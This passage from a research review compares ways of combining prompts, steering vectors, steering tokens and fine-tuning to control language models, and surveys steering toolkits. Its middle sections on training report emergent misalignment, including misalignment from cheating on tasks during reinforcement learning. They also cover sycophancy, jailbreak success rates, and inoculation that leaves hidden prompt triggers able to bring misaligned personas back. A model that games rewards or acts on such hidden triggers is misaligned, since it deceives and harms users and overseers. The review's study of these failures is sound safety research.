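| Method | Two, familiar | Two, unfamiliar | Three, familiar | Three, unfamiliar | Order effect (two / three) | Quality (two / three) |
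|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | none | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | none | 4.7 / 4.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 7.8 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Steering tokens, no "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 / 55.8 | 4.8 / 4.8 |
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 5.3 / 25.5 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
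| Tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 4.4 / 15.2 | 4.9 / 4.9 |

(Another table in the paper gives smaller order effects for this model, but the combination still has the smallest one for three behaviours.)

The unfamiliar combinations are harder in themselves, since written instructions, which involved no training on pairs, also did worse on them. The collapse of activation steering is weak evidence of how well the method can work at its best, because Radevski and colleagues added all the vectors at one layer with the same strength. The targets were also exact requirements, which averaged-difference vectors already handle badly one at a time.

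#### Merged adapters against tokens

The researchers trained one LoRA adapter per behaviour on the same data as the steering tokens, then merged the adapters with DARE. On familiar combinations, the merged adapters did about as well as steering tokens placed side by side without "and". The tokens did better with "and", but that lead came from training the "and" token, and the adapters had no equivalent step. On unfamiliar combinations, even the tokens without "and" beat the adapters, by 17 points for two behaviours and 16 for three. An adapter changes the computation in every layer, while the model processes a steering token like any other part of the prompt. That may make separately trained tokens easier to combine, though the experiment does not test this.

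#### Tokens and instructions together

Combining tokens with written instructions also worked on other models. The next table gives the percentage of successful answers on unfamiliar combinations of three behaviours.

| Model | Instructions | Steering tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3B | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
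| Llama 8B | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Combining written instructions with tokens beat instructions alone on all eight models and tokens alone on seven. The instructions also made the result depend less on the order of the requirements. When Radevski and colleagues added a fourth requirement, JSON output, to Qwen3 14B, tokens alone succeeded 53.5% of the time, with a gap of 60 points between the best and worst orders. Instructions alone succeeded 64.4% of the time, with a gap of 19.5 points, and the combination succeeded 67.5% of the time, with a gap of 25.5 points.

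Steering tokens take far more work to prepare than a prompt. Each one needed 50,000 training examples, and training requires access to the model's gradients. For one behaviour at a time, the extra work was hardly worth it. On Qwen3 8B, instructions succeeded 91.7% of the time, tokens 92.0% and both together 91.5%.

### When the second control only repeats the first

Combining two controls with equal scores can still help if they fail on different requests. On Llama 8B, steering tokens and instructions scored within a point of each other on three unfamiliar behaviours. But tokens did better when the combination included a format such as title case, and instructions did better when it included the limit of 70–90 words. Using both largely removed these weaknesses. The comparison did not include a prompt that gives every instruction twice, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

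A second control can also help when the first has reached its limit. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 models towards and away from five personality traits. They raised the strength of each mean-difference vector until the text stopped being fluent, kept the layer and strength with the largest effect, and then added an established personality prompt. Vector steering hardly worked on the smallest Gemma model, which they dropped. On the other 13, combining the vector with the prompt worked better than using either alone.

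Blas and colleagues used a score with a maximum of 10, on which a model that did not respond to steering would get 6. On Qwen3 1.7B, the prompt scored 8.1, the vector 9.2 and the two together 9.6. Across the models, the combination scored 5.6% to 21.9% higher than the prompt alone and 3.3% to 26.7% higher than the vector alone. The vectors were already near the greatest strength that kept the text fluent, so the prompt probably added an effect that a stronger vector could not have. However, the answers were short, and the researchers did not test the combination's effect on other tasks or try a more forceful prompt.

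If a steering vector only repeated what a prompt does, it should be able to replace the prompt. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B playing 100 survey participants. Normally, the model first writes about a time the participant felt grateful and then answers questions about feelings. Fan replaced the writing step with a gratitude vector.

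At a strength of about 2.7, the vector raised reported gratitude to the level the writing task had produced. But at 2.5 it had already raised elevation, a related feeling, above the writing task's level, so no single strength matched the prompt on both. This is partly because the writing was left out, and leaving it out raised elevation even without a vector. For a second state, lack of control, the vector exceeded the prompt's effect even at the lowest strength Fan tried. Steering the opposite way, towards feeling in control, also lowered the participants' stated desire for predictability, which the writing task had not reliably changed.

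## What happens when steering or prompts are used during training?

A prompt or steering vector used during training can change what a model learns, and the change remains after the developer removes the prompt or vector. In the best-studied use, developers use the prompt or vector to induce an unwanted trait during training, which is meant to keep the trait out of the weights. This often works in ordinary tests, but the trait can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Steering during training can also change how readily the model refuses harmful requests. Developers can also use steering to make a model's answers more varied during reinforcement learning, which brought large gains on a small model. Training weights and activations together has brought small and uneven gains.

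### Training a model to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduces KL-then-steer, a method meant to steer a chat model away from harmful answers without making it worse at ordinary requests. It first trains the model's weights with the steering vector added on harmless requests, so that the steered model's predictions stay close to those of the unsteered model, as measured by the KL divergence. The trained model is then steered as usual.

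The training adjusts the weights to cancel the vector's effect on harmless text, but doesn't push them to cancel it on harmful requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original model and was almost as helpful on harmless requests.

KL-then-steer still needs the steering vector after training. More recent methods steer the model only during training, towards a trait the developer doesn't want.

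### Preventative steering

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the developer intended. For instance, training on answers that contain medical mistakes can lead it to invent things more often on any subject. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed preventing this with steering. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. An automatic procedure can produce one from just a plain-language description of the trait (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The vector is a difference in means, taken at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

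Preventative steering has three steps:

1. The developer makes a vector for the trait that the training data might teach.
2. During fine-tuning, code adds this vector to the residual stream, which pushes the model towards the trait.
3. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the vector.

Steering a model towards a trait during fine-tuning can limit how much of that trait it learns, because fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as needed to make the sample answers probable. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of $s = 3$ along the trait's direction, and the steering vector supplies $c = 2$. In this simplified picture, the weights learn only $s - c = 1$, and only that shift remains when the vector is removed.

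Chen and colleagues tested preventative steering on training data that normally makes a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. It suppressed these traits and largely preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

The alternative to steering during training is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector at run time. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two while teaching Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They expected even true facts to increase hallucination. Unfamiliar facts and invented claims are much alike from the model's perspective, so training it to state such facts may make it more likely to invent claims.

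Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Preventative steering and subtraction at run time could both bring hallucination back down to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction. Subtraction also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, which preventative steering did not.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which doesn't teach any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. This fits the simplified picture, in which the weights learn $-c$, a push away from the trait, when $s = 0$. Preventative steering can therefore do more than offset the effect of bad data, and the extra change may be unwanted.

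### Side effects on refusal

Accuracy on MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that shows sycophancy or hallucination, and added the matching vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded and how strongly the model still showed the trait.

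| Trait | Model | Harmful requests that succeed, strength 0 | Harmful requests that succeed, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
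| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the traits at levels of 89% to 100%. The hallucination vector reduced hallucination by at most 30 points, but it reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points. Most of that second reduction came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% on every model. For each model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent. Checking only knowledge, coherence and the target trait would therefore have missed the largest effect, the drop in successful harmful requests.

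The effect was an improvement in this case, perhaps because the hallucination data had damaged refusal. Before any steering, Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues think much of the vector's effect came from counteracting this damage.

The safety tests sometimes disagreed. At high strengths of the hallucination vector, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–30% and 37–43% of unsafe requests on XSTest, although they had almost stopped complying on HarmBench. For sycophancy, scores on at least two of the three safety tests moved in different directions on every model. On Qwen2.5 14B, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, a safer result, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

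Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and report no confidence intervals, so the small shifts for sycophancy may be noise. Their results also don't show whether preventative steering works better than subtracting the vectors at run time, because they tested subtraction only on the original models, before fine-tuning, when trait levels were just 4% to 34%.

Preventative steering also reduced hallucination much less here than in Chen and Arditi's test. They steered every layer and trained on true facts rather than deliberate hallucinations. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

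### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), describe a version of this idea that uses a prompt instead of a vector. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the sample answers unchanged, and drops the instruction after training.

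Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish without capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training pushes the model less towards producing it everywhere.

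The method also works on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general bad behaviour on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. An instruction describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also protected against the effects of insecure code, but a similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

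The method has since been used in commercial training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment that came from cheating on tasks during Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. The method also combines well with alignment pretraining, which aims a model's original training at good behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, both in models pretrained this way and in one that was not.

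#### Choosing the prompt

Wichers and colleagues looked for a way to pick a good instruction before training. They used four kinds of flawed data: code that only passes the given test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, mathematics answers that always agree with the user, and toxic replies from an online forum. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it protected the model when used in training. The correlation between these two measurements ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth, the untuned model did not follow the instructions, so the first measurement did not help in choosing one.

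Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against sycophancy much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because training changes how the model interprets the instruction.

A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, casts doubt on the sycophancy result. A model that no longer agrees with a false claim should also give the right answer, but the paper reports that inoculated models rarely did so on a stricter version of the mathematics test.

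### When the suppressed trait comes back

Inoculation can leave the trait in the model, where certain prompts can still trigger it. Tan and colleagues had already seen misalignment return under some prompts about code. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that entirely innocent prompts could bring it back. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

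Another of their experiments used answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from the training data. They inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of those gave that name in at most 1% of answers. But when they put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

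Dubiński and colleagues also trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using either the model's own wrong answers or another model's. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on the other model's. Under similar or opposite prompts, training on its own answers left no misalignment. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the result is relevant there. But in a related test, training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3 32B.

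#### Why a fixed prompt leaves a trigger

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed training prompt can make what the model learns depend on that prompt being present. Even an irrelevant prompt can have this effect, which can also weaken traits the developer wanted to keep. Some of inoculation prompting's apparent protection against unwanted traits therefore comes from testing the model without a prompt that was always present in training.

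Rewording the prompt from one example to the next reduced this effect. However, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that using a smaller set of prompts gave better protection. Both results could be explained if part of the protection comes from tying the trait to particular words. Varying the words would then make the protection somewhat weaker but give a fairer test.

The risk also differs between models and datasets. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 32B. They found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 under a harmless cue, similar to the low rate in the original experiment.

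#### Hiding the trigger

One proposed remedy is a label that no user can type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, with such a label, the trigger brought back the unwanted trait at most 6% of the time on every model tested, and that the models kept the wanted trait.

A secret label does not always stop people from triggering misalignment with ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a 2026 paper on a related method, also used an invented token during training, placed in prompts about the model's environment. Prompts with ordinary words such as "quarantine" then raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in the training data, evidently because the model had linked the token to those words.

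Developers may be able to search for such triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought a trait back most strongly produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt.

### Supplying the trait through the weights

Riché and colleagues built a third version, which supplies the trait through a LoRA adapter instead of a prompt or a vector. They train one adapter only on the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. After training, they discard the first adapter.

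In nine setups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait, the adapters offered better trade-offs between the two traits on average than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. However, the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the advantage is.

The methods differed more clearly in three setups where the model could not or would not show the trait when asked. In one, the sample answers were in French encoded with an invented cipher, and the aim was to learn the French without the cipher. The other two involved hate speech, which the model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups, preventative steering worked in two of the three, and the adapters did well in all three.

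The basic adapter also created no new triggers in three setups where inoculation prompts did. But the model learned less of the wanted trait with the adapter than with a prompt or a vector. Adding gates to the adapter recovered much of the trait but also created some triggers, though weaker ones than the prompts created.

### Steering to vary the answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a different problem, because a model can't learn from behaviour that it never shows. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each question and each answer gets a reward $r_g$. Training then raises or lowers the answer's probability according to its advantage,

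$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. A developer who wants expert-level explanations can add a bonus for them. But if no answer in the group is at expert level, the bonus makes no difference.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, create the missing variety by steering. VSPO (vector-steered policy optimisation) writes each answer in a group at a different steering strength $\beta_g$, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and sets the reward to

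$$r_g = r_0 + \alpha\,\beta_g.$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the behaviour counts. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, that a correct answer earns 1, and that a wrong one earns 0.

| Steering strength | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| −0.15 | no | −0.15 | −1.58 |
| 0 | yes | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | yes | 1.15 | 1.16 |
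| 0.3 | no | 0.30 | −0.63 |

The correct answer steered at strength 0.15 gains the most, while the most strongly steered answer loses because it is wrong. The update applies to the model without the steering vector, so the finished model needs no steering.

Zhang and colleagues tested VSPO mainly on Qwen3 4B. The next table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for separate training runs towards expert and elementary explanations. A language model rated the explanations, with higher numbers for more expert ones.

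| Method | Expert target: level | Accuracy | Elementary target: level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 21.4 | 64.9% |
| GRPO with a bonus for the behaviour | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| GRPO with an instruction while writing answers | 30.5 | 59.2% | 26.1 | 52.9% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

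The fourth row gives the closest comparison between a prompt and a vector, because that method also removes its control before the update. The prompt barely changed the level on this test. It worked much better on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where it reached 20.1 for elementary explanations, almost the same as VSPO's 19.9. However, VSPO's accuracy was eight points higher.

VSPO also helped the model resist misleading hints. When a question came with a wrong answer and pressure to agree with it, the original model was right 23.6% of the time, which left many groups with no correct answer to learn from. VSPO raised accuracy to 64.2%, the highest of the methods tested.

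One likely reason for these gains is that the steered answers stay close to what the model would write anyway. The original model assigned them much higher probability than prompted answers or answers rewritten by another model. The same vector also kept working as the weights changed, so there was no need to recompute it.

VSPO's weak point is that its reward depends on the steering strength, not on what the answer contains. If the vector doesn't produce the intended behaviour, VSPO rewards something else. Zhang and colleagues say the method's key limitation is that it depends on a good vector. They built most of their vectors from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten. They also proved that VSPO can learn faster than GRPO with a bonus, but only in a simplified one-step problem where steering already makes the best choice relatively more likely.

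### Training weights and activations together

The methods above use steering or a prompt during training and then remove it. Adila and colleagues, whose first-order analysis showed how far steering can imitate fine-tuning, instead keep the steering. They train a LoRA together with an activation adapter, which applies low-rank steering after the block, and keep both after training.

Their two-dimensional example shows how the combination can change a block's input and its MLP's contribution independently. A block receives a number $x$, computes $F(x) = \max(0, x)$ and outputs $(x + F(x),\, 0)$. Suppose the task requires $(F(x),\, 0)$ instead.

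| | $x = 3$ | $x = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | (6, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Required output | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Steering alone, halving the output | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Fine-tuning alone, moving $F(x)$ to the second place | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| Both, with steering then keeping only $F(x)$ | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

The combination succeeds because fine-tuning moves $F(x)$ to a separate place, where steering can pick it out.

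#### Why the two updates overlap

Simply training both at once brought little benefit, because both learned much the same thing. Let $R$ be a matrix of the errors that the model still makes on the training examples, $Y$ the block's outputs and $F$ the features inside the MLP. Early in training, the steering update $\delta h$ and the weight update $\delta W$ are roughly proportional to

$$\delta h \propto R\,Y^{\top}, \qquad \delta W \propto R\,F^{\top}.$$

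Both updates start from the same errors. If $Y$ and $F$ also give the most weight to the same errors, the updates push the output in the same directions. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, but in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest directions of the two updates nearly coincided at the three layers that Adila and colleagues checked.

Their remedy is to keep the two at right angles. If $V$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans LoRA's output directions, they replace the activation adapter's output matrix $W_2$ with

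$$(I - VV^{\top})\,W_2.$$

This constraint removes whatever the adapter shares with LoRA. For example, if LoRA writes only along (1, 0), an adapter direction of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The cosine between the two methods' effects then fell close to zero, while the adapter's weights stayed large enough to have an effect.

#### How much joint training gains

The table gives accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and a test of common sense (Winogrande).

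| Model | Task | LoRA, rank 8 | Activation adapter | Both, unconstrained | Both, at right angles | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BoolQ | 84.7 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Winogrande | 57.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BoolQ | 84.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
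| Gemma 3 1B | Winogrande | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | GSM8K | 37.6 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | BoolQ | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Winogrande | 84.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.0 |

Adila and colleagues report that training a LoRA and an activation adapter jointly beats either method alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure matches Llama's lead over the rank-8 LoRA on BoolQ, but the activation adapter alone did better than that LoRA, and joint training beat the adapter by 2.3 points. Across the nine rows of results, constrained joint training beat the better of the two methods in six, by at most 2.3 points. The constraint added 0.7 points on average.

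Joint training also trains almost twice as many parameters as the rank-8 LoRA, so a rank-16 LoRA is a fairer comparison. Compared with the rank-16 LoRA, joint training scored higher in five rows and lower in three, including 5 points lower on Winogrande with Llama. On these tasks, the larger LoRA did about as well and is simpler to train.

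## What do software toolkits let a user combine?

IBM's AI Steerability 360 toolkit can combine a prompt, a change to the weights, a change to the activations and a decoding method in one operation, but it accepts only one control of each kind. Most other open tools work only on activations. Some run much faster, and some can apply several steering vectors at once. Users of all these tools still have to work out which order of controls is best and how much each control contributed.

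### How a pipeline works

Miehling and colleagues call a model together with its controls a steering pipeline. The user names a base model and lists the controls to apply. IBM suggests, for example, combining a LoRA fine-tune with reward-guided decoding. One command prepares the controls, fine-tuning the model or computing a steering vector if necessary. The toolkit uses Hugging Face's software library, and a second command generates text from a request just as it would with an ordinary Hugging Face model.

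The toolkit prepares the controls in a fixed order: weights, activations, input, output. IBM's *Steering Pipelines* explains that fine-tuning has to come first because activation steering should take account of any change to the weights. When the model generates text, the input control rewrites the prompt and the toolkit attaches the hooks that change the activations. The output control then picks tokens while the hooks are active, so a decoding method chooses among continuations from the steered model.

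IBM's toolkit still allowed only one control per surface in March 2026, according to *Core*, the reference for its pipeline code, though IBM had said in September 2025 that it was working on removing this limit. To use two steering vectors in one pipeline, a developer has to write them as a single control. Someone who wants two rounds of fine-tuning has to save the model after the first and load it as the base for the second. The toolkit is therefore little help in repeating Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments on the order of changes, which applied pairs of changes to the weights.

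### Four parts of an activation-steering method

Many activation-steering methods differ in only one or two steps. Miehling and colleagues divide each method into four parts, so that a developer can replace one and keep the rest:

- The estimator makes the steering vector from data.
- The selector chooses where to steer, such as a layer.
- The transform changes the activations there.
- The gate decides at each step whether to apply the change.

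The table shows how the toolkit builds three methods. CAA is contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery and colleagues, and ActAdd is the "Love" minus "Hate" method from Turner and colleagues. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers individual attention heads.

| Part | CAA | ActAdd | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | average difference over many pairs of texts | difference between two texts, kept separate for each token position | a small classifier trained on each attention head |
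| Selector | one layer | one layer | the heads with the most accurate classifiers |
| Transform | add the scaled vector to the residual stream | add the scaled vectors to the residual stream | add a vector to each chosen head |
| Gate | always open | always open | always open |

CAA produces one direction, which it can add at any token. ActAdd produces a sequence of directions tied to token positions, so the toolkit adds them only once, when the model first reads the prompt.

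Miehling and colleagues used the toolkit's version of contrastive activation addition (CAA) to make Llama 2 less sycophantic, as Panickssery and colleagues had done. The unsteered model agreed with a user who claimed to be a renowned researcher, while the steered model declined to take a side.

### Testing how strong a control should be

The toolkit has two more components for comparing pipelines. A use case contains the test questions and the rules for scoring answers. A benchmark runs several pipelines on the same use case, repeats each run to allow for randomness, and can try a range of settings automatically.

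Miehling and colleagues demonstrated this with PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), which makes a model pay more attention to a chosen part of the prompt. At selected attention heads, it raises the weight of the chosen tokens relative to all others. If those tokens have a share $s$ of a head's attention and PASTA multiplies their weight by $\alpha$, their new share is

$$\frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s + (1-s)}.$$

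An instruction with 20% of the attention would get 56% at $\alpha = 5$, 79% at 15 and 88% at 30.

They applied PASTA to the instructions in IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, using Qwen2.5 1.5B. They steered layers 8 to 23 at strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, with ten runs each. A second model rated the quality of the answers. The best strength was about 10 to 15. Above that, the model followed fewer instructions and the quality of its answers fell further. One likely reason is that strong steering leaves too little attention for the rest of the prompt, which contains the task.

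### Attention steering with a guided search

IBM's *Composite Steering for Truthfulness*, a worked example for the toolkit, combines PASTA with DeAL (decoding-time alignment). DeAL steers the output by searching among possible continuations:

1. The model writes several continuations of a fixed length, called the lookahead.
2. A reward function scores each one.
3. DeAL keeps the best and extends them, repeating the process until the answer is finished.

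The test used Qwen2.5 1.5B and 147 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. PASTA strengthened an instruction to answer truthfully and not to repeat popular false claims. It acted on two heads in each of three layers, because steering too many heads can damage the model's ability to respond. PASTA's strength settings are therefore not comparable with those in the IFEval test. DeAL started with eight candidates and kept four at each step.

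A larger Qwen model judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of truthful answers, then the percentage of informative ones, averaged over five runs.

| PASTA strength | No DeAL | DeAL, lookahead 15 | DeAL, lookahead 20 | DeAL, lookahead 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PASTA | 27.9 / 86.9 | 48.3 / 54.0 | 42.3 / 64.9 | 40.3 / 68.8 |
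| 1 | 24.8 / 87.8 | 45.7 / 55.0 | 42.7 / 65.2 | 41.1 / 70.1 |
| 5 | 29.1 / 89.8 | 48.3 / 56.5 | 47.2 / 65.3 | 44.4 / 68.0 |
| 20 | 27.3 / 89.7 | 49.1 / 55.6 | 49.5 / 65.6 | 46.5 / 65.2 |

DeAL made the model much more truthful but much less informative. PASTA alone had little effect on truthfulness. At a strength of 1, PASTA multiplies attention by 1, so it should change nothing, but that run scored 3 points below the unsteered model. If the two runs used the same prompt, differences of about 3 points can arise by chance. PASTA's other results without DeAL were all within about 3 points of the unsteered score.

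The best combination had a PASTA strength of 20 and a lookahead of 20. It was 7 points more truthful than DeAL alone with the same lookahead, and about as informative. It also beat DeAL with a lookahead of 15 by 1 point on truthfulness and 12 on informativeness. Its truthfulness was 49.5%, compared with the roughly 42% expected if the separate effects of PASTA and DeAL added up, in either percentage points or log-odds. This was the best of nine combinations, so its score may be partly luck, but PASTA at strengths of 5 and 20 also raised truthfulness by 4 to 7 points in every test with a lookahead of 20 or 25.

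Miehling and colleagues hypothesize that PASTA amplifies the instruction, which makes the candidate answers more varied and gives DeAL better ones to choose from. This would explain how PASTA could help DeAL without improving the average answer on its own. Comparing the variety and the best scores of the candidates with and without PASTA would test the idea.

#### Limits of the truthfulness test

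DeAL's reward function compared each candidate with TruthfulQA's own lists of correct and incorrect answers and preferred wording closer to the correct ones. The results therefore show what PASTA adds to a search that has access to these answers. A deployed system would need a reward function that works without them, and combining it with PASTA might give different results.

The judge also made clear mistakes. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, TruthfulQA's answer is August 2, 1776. The judge rated all five of the unsteered model's answers untruthful, although at least one gave that date. It rated the combination's five answers truthful but uninformative, including one that stated the date in a complete sentence. Some of the apparent loss of information may therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

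### Other open tools

The main weakness of AI Steerability 360 is speed. It uses Hugging Face's library, which gives easy access to a model's internals, but Miehling and colleagues note that the library is much slower than vLLM, an open program for serving many requests at once, which makes it hard to check a steered model on large tests such as MMLU. They presented the toolkit at the ACL conference in July 2026 and aim to support vLLM Hook, an IBM add-on that changes activations inside vLLM.

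The table compares the toolkit with four other tools. Miehling and colleagues class EasySteer, EasyEdit2 and vLLM Hook as tools for controlling internal states.

| Tool | Control surfaces | Several controls at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Steerability 360 | all four | one per surface | limited by Hugging Face's library |
| EasySteer | activations | several vectors and methods | 81–91% of unsteered vLLM with three vectors, in batches |
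| EasyEdit2 | activations | several vectors | 34 tokens a second for a single request; no batches |
| vLLM Hook | activations | developers describe one vector per request | "small" slowdown, with no figure |
| vLLM-Lens | activations | different operations on different requests | about 20% slower than plain vLLM when reading activations |

Miehling and colleagues put two more Python libraries, pyvene and Dialz, in the same group. Neither was part of the speed tests described below.

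Even when these tools don't provide prompting or fine-tuning themselves, a user can put any prompt in front of a request and can usually load a model that someone has already fine-tuned. Combining activation steering with a guided search such as DeAL is harder, because the search has to run inside the program that generates the text.

#### EasySteer and EasyEdit2

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe a tool built on vLLM. The tool can limit a steering vector to particular layers, positions or tokens, and apply several vectors in the same run. They timed it on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using all-zero vectors so that steering would not change the length of the answers.

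With long answers in batches and steering at every layer, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens a second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older tools. Most of this advantage came from handling many requests together. On one long request at a time, EasySteer produced 57 tokens a second, compared with 35 for repeng, 34 for EasyEdit2 and 28 for pyreft. Applying three vectors also slowed EasySteer more on single requests than on batches. Single requests ran at 77% of vLLM's normal speed on long answers and 66% on short ones. All these timings, including those for the competing tools, come from EasySteer's developers.

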